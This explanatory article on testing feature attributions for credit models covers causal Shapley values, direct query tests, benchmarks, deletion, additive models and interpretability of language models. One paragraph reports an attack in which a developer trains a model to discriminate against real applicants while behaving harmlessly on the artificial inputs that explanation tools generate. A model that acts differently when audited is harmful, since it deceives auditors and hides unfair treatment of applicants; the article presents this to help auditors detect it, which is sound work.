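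Causal versions of the Shapley value try to account for how features affect one another. They replace "the features in $S$ are known" with "someone sets the features in $S$ to these values", which researchers write with the operator "do". Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, define the value of a set of features as

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[Y \mid \mathrm{do}(X_S = x_S)\big]$$

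where $Y$ is the real outcome, such as repayment. Causal Shapley values use the model's output $f(X)$ in place of $Y$. An applicant who wants a better score is interested in $f$, while a lender who wants to know what makes people repay is interested in $Y$.

Both versions need a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The earlier applicant, with an income of 4, a debt ratio of 0.2 and a score of 2, shows how much the graph matters. In that example, people who earned 4 had an average debt ratio of 0.5, and people with a debt ratio of 0.2 earned 6 on average. At least three causal graphs could explain this pattern.

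| Assumption | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Something else affects both | −2 | +6 |
| Income affects the debt ratio | −3.5 | +7.5 |
| The debt ratio affects income | −3 | +7 |

If income affects the debt ratio, setting income to 4 also raises the expected debt ratio to 0.5, so the expected score falls from −2 to −7. Setting the debt ratio to 0.2 first leaves income at its average of 5, and the expected score rises from −2 to 4. Averaging over the two orders gives −3.5 for income and +7.5 for the debt ratio. The model, applicant and data are the same in every row, and we can't tell from the correlation between income and debt which row is right.

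Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention*, object that intervening on a whole feature mixes the influence it inherits from its causes with the influence it adds itself. Their method, DAG-SHAP, intervenes on the arrows of the graph one at a time. If income affects the debt ratio, income gets −2 for its direct effect on the score and another −3 for the higher debt ratio that usually accompanies an income at this level. The debt ratio gets +9 because this applicant's debts are much lower than expected at that income.

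In Sun and colleagues' example, a second feature equals the first plus an independent amount that is never negative, and the output is the larger of the two, which is always the second. At an input of (1, 2), the first feature supplied 1 and the second added 1. Sun and colleagues report attributions of ¾ and 1¼ when they set whole features, and 1½ and ½ when they set arrows. But they start from an output of 0 and then let the second feature's independent amount average ½. If that amount starts at 0 throughout, setting whole features gives ½ and 1½, while setting arrows gives 1 and 1, which match the amounts supplied. The corrected example therefore supports their method better than the published numbers do.

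Even with the right graph, hidden causes can prevent the data from determining the values, as they did with the discounts. Witter and colleagues prove that checking each feature by itself is enough to tell whether the data determine the values. For a credit model with 30 features, that means 30 checks instead of about a billion, one for each combination. The checks take the graph as given, so they can't reveal an arrow or a hidden cause that the analyst left out.

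A causal attribution still explains why this case differs from the average. Sun and colleagues state that they are dividing up one prediction, which is different from estimating the effect of a change. The refused applicant above needed to know that a $15,000 raise would be enough if their debt payments stayed the same, and no way of dividing their −7 points gives that figure.

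## How can a claim about influence be tested directly?

Lenders A, B and C gave one applicant identical attributions, but rerunning each model once with an income of 4.5 instead of 4 tells them apart. The score rises by a point with Lender A, falls by a point with Lender B and stays the same with Lender C.

The right test depends on the question.

| Question | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Does the feature affect this output? | Change it over the range of interest and hold the other inputs fixed |
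| In which direction? | Compare the outputs above and below its current value |
| Does it act together with another feature? | Change each one alone, then both (interaction indices extend this to many features) |
| Does its effect depend on conditions? | Repeat the test in each regime, or search for regimes with regional-effect methods |
| How strongly does it count as evidence of repayment? | Compare how often the observation occurs among people who repaid and people who defaulted |
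| Would a change in the applicant's life get them the loan? | Rerun the model with every input that the change would alter |

### How many queries are enough?

A tester has to try several values because a single query can mislead. For example, Lender B subtracts 1 point if income rises to 4.5 but adds 2 points if it rises to 5.

Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many, for the question of whether the output responds at all when a feature rises by up to $\delta$. Their test picks $n$ values at random in that range, runs the model on each, and reports an influence if the output ever changes. A model that ignores the feature never changes its output, so the specificity is 1. For the sensitivity they give

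$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the smallest change in output that the tester cares about, and $L$ is the steepest slope the model can have. Suppose the output changes by $\varepsilon$ at some value of the feature. Because the slope never exceeds $L$, the change can't disappear within a distance of $\varepsilon/L$ on either side. Any query in this stretch of width $2\varepsilon/L$ would detect the change, and a random query lands there with probability $2\varepsilon/(L\delta)$. The sensitivity is the chance that at least one of the $n$ queries lands there. With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, each query has a 40% chance of detecting the change, and five queries give a sensitivity of 92%.

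The derivation assumes that the whole stretch lies inside the tested range. But the response is often largest at the edge of the range, because many effects keep growing, and then only half of the stretch lies inside. Take a model that is flat up to ½ and then rises with a slope of 1, tested between 0 and 1 with $\varepsilon = ½$. Half of all queries land on the flat part and miss the response, although the formula gives a single query a detection probability of 1. Replacing $2\varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon$ makes the formula safe, and the earlier example then needs 11 queries for a sensitivity above 90%.

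The number of queries needed grows quickly when several features may change together. With $p$ features, the chance that one query succeeds becomes $(2\varepsilon/(L\delta))^p$. For a watermark contained in 10 pixels, with the same values of $L$, $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ as above, Bilodeau and colleagues say that roughly 20,000 queries give a sensitivity of over 90%. Their formula gives 88% for 20,000 queries and reaches 90% at about 22,000. If the largest response is in a corner of the range, reaching 90% takes about 22 million random queries.

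Evenly spaced queries are much safer here. Three values per feature are enough to put every point in the range within 0.01 of a query, so 3¹⁰ = 59,049 runs would detect any response of this size, wherever it is. Each extra feature still triples the number of runs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of features for any method that starts with no information about the model except this limit on its slope.

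Testing the 10 features one at a time takes only 30 runs. This shows whether changing each feature alone affects the output, but it misses the influence of features that can substitute for one another. In the OR model at (1, 1), for example, changing either feature alone does not change the output.

All these guarantees require a value for $L$, which an outsider rarely has. Tree ensembles have no such $L$ because their output jumps. But their output is constant between jumps, and a developer can list the thresholds where jumps may occur. One query between each pair of neighbouring thresholds is then enough to determine how the output depends on a single feature, with the others fixed.

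### Queries that no real applicant would produce

When features are correlated, direct queries can create the same unrealistic combinations as marginal SHAP. A response that appears only in such cases proves that the model uses the feature, but that response may never affect an actual decision. Testers can reduce this problem by starting from real records and changing the feature only by amounts that occur among similar people. They can also change related inputs together, as in the earlier example where a $15,000 raise lowered the debt ratio, but the result then no longer measures the influence of income alone.

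Realistic queries also make it harder for a developer to deceive an auditor. Sarpong and Commey describe an attack in which a developer trains a model to discriminate against real people but behave harmlessly on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The same attack could defeat an auditor's queries if they look artificial. A copy of a real application with a slightly higher income would be hard for the model to distinguish from a real one.

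### Tests with a planted truth

Direct queries check one claim about one model. To find out whether an attribution method is generally reliable, researchers can build a problem with a known answer and see whether the method recovers it.

Katakam (2026) did this for tabular data in *AGOP-IxG*. Katakam generated three kinds of dataset, each with 5,000 cases, 20 features and three classes. Only five or six features determined the class, and the rest were noise. In the linear task, each class's score was a weighted sum of five features. The curved task used terms like $\sin(x_0)$ and $x_1^2$ and a few interactions, while the interaction task relied mainly on products of two features. Katakam trained a neural network on each dataset and repeated everything with four random seeds.

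The benchmark also introduced AGOP-IxG, which multiplies the gradient by a matrix that summarises the network's gradients over the training data, then by the feature's distance from its mean. The matrix strengthens directions in which the network often responds and removes those in which it rarely does. The table gives the average rank correlation between each method's attributions and the planted truth.

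| Method | Linear | Curved | Interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient × input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

No method was best on every measure. LIME was best at identifying the most important features in the linear task, with 91.5% correct compared with 89.5% for AGOP-IxG, but it came last on the other two tasks. On the curved task, SHAP and AGOP-IxG identified these features almost equally well. AGOP-IxG's clearest advantage was that it attributed less to noise features. On the curved task, they received 24% of its total attribution, compared with 41% for SHAP and 62% for LIME.

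The scores depend on Katakam's definition of true influence, which is the size of the slope times the feature's distance from its mean. This definition penalises SHAP even when SHAP is computed exactly. For the term $x_1^2$ at $x_1 = 1$, the true influence is 2 before rescaling, while the exact SHAP attribution is 0, because $x_1^2$ averages 1 in standardised data. The true influence also has no sign, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method gets the direction of influence right.

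A bigger problem with the noise measure is that the planted truth describes the formula that generated the data, while attributions are supposed to describe the network. Katakam reports that the networks reached 100% accuracy on training data whose labels contained random errors. They could only do that by memorising some of the errors, and they may well have used the noise features to do so. If they did, a method that gives those features little credit would score well despite missing something the networks do. Katakam scored only correctly classified test cases, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

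A better design checks what the model learned before scoring the explanations. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test for text classifiers. They add a known shortcut to the training data, such as a word that always accompanies one class, and confirm that the trained model relies on it. They then check whether the attributions rank that word near the top. A method that scores well can find this kind of shortcut but may still miss others, especially ones spread across many words.

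Finance has some established formulas that attribution methods can be tested against. EIN Presswire's *Interpretability in deep learning for finance* (2026) reports that Shapley values matched the known behaviour of the Heston option-pricing model better than LIME and other local methods did.

### Deletion and retraining

The correct attributions aren't known for real data, so researchers often score attributions by deletion. They replace features with neutral values, in order from largest attribution to smallest, and record how quickly the output falls. Insertion starts from a neutral input and restores the features in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

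The test's result depends heavily on the neutral value. The applicant with an income of 4 and a debt ratio of 0.2 has a linear credit score of 2.

| Replacement value | Score without the debt ratio | Score without income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average applicant (5 and 0.4) | −4 | 4 |
| Zero | 8 | −6 |

Deleting the debt ratio takes 6 points from the applicant in the first row and adds 6 in the second. Researchers will favour attributions whose baseline matches the value they substitute for a deleted feature, whether that is the average or zero.

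Deletion also produces unusual inputs. Blanking out either half of an image may lower a classifier's output simply because the classifier was never trained on such images. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Hooker and colleagues showing that this effect alone can account for a method's apparent faithfulness. They also cite a comparison of several popular scores in which the method that ranked highest on one score often ranked lowest on another.

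Hooker and colleagues instead proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), which deletes the top-ranked features from the training data as well as the test data and trains a new model from scratch. Because the new model is trained on data with the same blanks, they are no longer unusual inputs. If it is much less accurate than the original model, the deleted features contained information that the rest couldn't replace.

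But retraining tests a different model from the one explained. Suppose a diagnostic model uses only the first of two identical entries for a blood test. An attribution that gives all the credit to the first entry is correct. When researchers delete that entry and retrain, the new model uses the second and is just as accurate, so the correct attribution gets a poor score.

Katakam ran this test on two real datasets, deleting between 5% and 50% of the features. A larger drop in accuracy counts as a better result. On US census data, where the original network was 81.5% accurate, the average accuracy over this range of deletions ran from 78.8% for Integrated Gradients, the best of the five methods, to 80.1% for AGOP-IxG, the worst. On credit card defaults, the averages ran from 74.9% for LIME to 76.7% for gradient × input.

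Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features. The credit card result only weakly supports this, because the original network was 77.4% accurate, while always predicting "no default" would have been about 78% accurate. Deleting inputs from a network that does no better than this baseline can't reveal much about which inputs mattered, because there is little accuracy to lose.

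### Models whose effects can be read off

Some models need no attribution method because their structure separates the effects. In a generalised additive model with pairwise terms, for example, anyone can plot the curve for each feature and the surface for each pair. Developers usually include only a few pairs so that people can inspect them all.

Lender D, who values income more when debts are low, could be using such a model. This rule gives all four of the scores described earlier:

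score = −2 + (income − 5) − 35 × (debt ratio − 0.4) − 10 × (income − 5) × (debt ratio − 0.4).

An extra unit of income adds 1 − 10 × (debt ratio − 0.4) points. This is 3 points for our applicant, 1 point for someone with average debts, and a negative number for anyone with a debt ratio above 0.5. The attributions of −2 and +6 did not show that a raise would lower the scores of heavily indebted applicants, but the lender can see this from the formula and fix it before anyone applies.

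A term can still mislead when read on its own. Multiplied out, the same rule is 5 × income + 15 × debt ratio − 10 × income × debt ratio − 13. The debt ratio now has a positive coefficient, although the model hasn't changed, because that coefficient gives its effect at an income of zero, where the interaction term vanishes. To find how a higher debt ratio changes the result for an actual applicant, a reader has to add up all the terms that contain the debt ratio.

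Correlated features cause the same problem here as they do for attributions. The curves show exactly what this model does, but training it again might produce different curves, because the data don't determine how to split an effect between two copies of a blood test.

The loss in accuracy varies by task. In Thackshanaramana's comparison on 24 tabular datasets, logistic regression was 3.5 percentage points less accurate than XGBoost. A model with curves and pairs should lose less because it is more flexible than logistic regression, but the comparison didn't include one. The loss can be large for images, as Enouen and Liu found with photos of birds. But all the class scores in Katakam's three synthetic tasks are sums of terms with at most two features each, so an additive model with pairs could represent them exactly.

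A lender can train an additive model and a complex one on its own data and compare their accuracy on held-out applicants. If the additive model is about as accurate, there is little reason to use the complex one, whose attributions are open to dispute.

### Changing what happens inside a language model

Banks increasingly use language models, which have no readable curves. In *Beyond the black box*, published by Risk.net in September, two Barclays analysts discuss applying mechanistic interpretability to these models (Tatsat and Shater, 2026). Researchers in this field study the computations inside a network, and their experiments can change those computations as well as observe them.

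In a preprint, Tatsat and Shater (2025) converted the activity at each layer of GPT-2, an early language model, into a prediction of the next word. After the prompt "With good earnings the stock price of company will likely", the early layers favoured "fall" over "rise", and the later layers favoured "rise". This shows the stage at which the preference for "rise" appeared, but not which parts of the network produced it.

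To find those parts, they swapped activity between two runs:

1. Run the model on a normal prompt and save its internal activity.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt that should lead to a different answer.
3. Replace the activity of one component in the second run with its saved activity from the first.
4. Measure how far this moves the answer back towards the correct word.

The components were attention heads, which pass information between words. GPT-2 Small has 12 in each of its 12 layers. On prompts about subjects such as revenue, debt and interest rates, some heads in layers 8 and 10 pushed the model towards the correct word, while some in layer 9 pushed it away from that word.

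The description of this experiment must leave something out. In the example, the normal and corrupted prompts are identical until the last word, which is "increase" in one and "decrease" in the other. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so if it has to predict that last word, all the earlier activity is the same in both runs and swapping it between them would have no effect. A clearer test would change "revenue grows" to "revenue shrinks" and leave the last word for the model to predict.

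Tatsat and Shater also describe steering with sparse autoencoders, the networks that break a layer's activity into thousands of separate features. If $h$ lists the strengths of these features, the experimenter adds a chosen change $\Delta h$ and converts the result back into activity:

$$\hat{x}' = W_{\text{dec}}(h + \Delta h)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$ does the conversion, and the rest of the model then runs on the altered activity $\hat{x}'$.

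Steering could test claims that input attributions can't express. Suppose a language model reads loan applications that don't mention ethnicity. An attribution method may attribute much of the decision to the applicant's address, but it can't show whether the model used the address to infer house prices or ethnicity. If researchers can find an internal feature for ethnicity, they can steer the model by suppressing it, leave the address unchanged, and see whether the decision changes. In a 2026 talk, Jin says that a mechanistic explanation should identify the computation responsible for a behaviour and predict how interventions will change it. This is a much stricter test than explaining the result after the experiment.

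The result still depends on whether the internal feature's label is accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* reports that different teams produced different maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no logical connection to religion. For practical uses such as lie detection, these maps generally worked no better than simpler methods.

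Tatsat and Shater's preprint starts from the view that single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but more recent work is more hopeful. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi reports that Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (a neuron's positive and negative responses, counted separately) in one large open model have one main function. In thezvi's view, this is important progress, but the excitement about it went too far. Even a neuron with a clear function may have no effect on a particular loan decision, so testing its influence would still require an intervention.

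Many banks can't run these experiments because the experiments require access to the model's internals. On Hacker News, ashater, apparently Shater, wrote that the industry mostly uses vendors' closed models, which are very hard to validate or interpret. A bank using a closed model can still change the inputs and record the answers.

### What a report of an attribution must state

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes or relies on attributions, so that another researcher can reproduce the numbers and judge whether they suit the question. The table applies the checklist to the linear credit score and the applicant with attributions of −2 for income and +6 for the debt ratio.

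| Item | For this applicant |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Model and output explained | 2 × income − 30 × debt ratio; the output is the score, not the chance of repayment |
| 2. Features and display | Income in tens of thousands of dollars, debt ratio as a fraction; signs kept, no rescaling |
| 3. Baseline | The average applicant, with an income of 5, a debt ratio of 0.4 and a score of −2 |
| 4. Meaning of absence | Marginal |
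| 5. Path, orders or sampling | Both orders of the two features |
| 6. Properties guaranteed | Completeness, linearity, zero for unused features |
| 7. Approximation error | None, because the calculation is exact |
| 8. Sanity check | With coefficients of −1 and 10, the attributions would change to +1 and −2 |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Setting the debt ratio to 0.4 lowers the score by 6; raising income to 4.1 changes its attribution only to −1.8 |
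| 10. Known failure modes | Income and debt are correlated, and conditional SHAP would give −4.5 and +8.5 |

Most of these items are short, and some prevent serious misreadings. Item 1 keeps readers from treating score points as evidence of repayment. Items 3 and 4 explain why another analyst could get different numbers from the same model.

A faithfulness score also needs a point of comparison. In Sarpong and Commey's example, a credit-risk model that outputs a probability has an "infidelity" of 0.012. This is the average squared gap between the change in output that the attributions predict and the actual change when the inputs change by small random amounts. The typical gap is therefore about 0.11, or 11 percentage points. Whether that is good depends on how much the probability moved, which the example doesn't give.

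Even a complete checklist can leave the applicant's question unanswered. If Lenders A, B and C all described their models only as "a neural network", their entries for income could be the same. The deletion check wouldn't distinguish them either, since setting income to the average of 5 raises the score by 2 with all three. So the report should also state the claim that the attribution is meant to support and the result of testing that claim directly. If the claim is that a $5,000 raise would help this applicant, the report should give the score at an income of 4.5.
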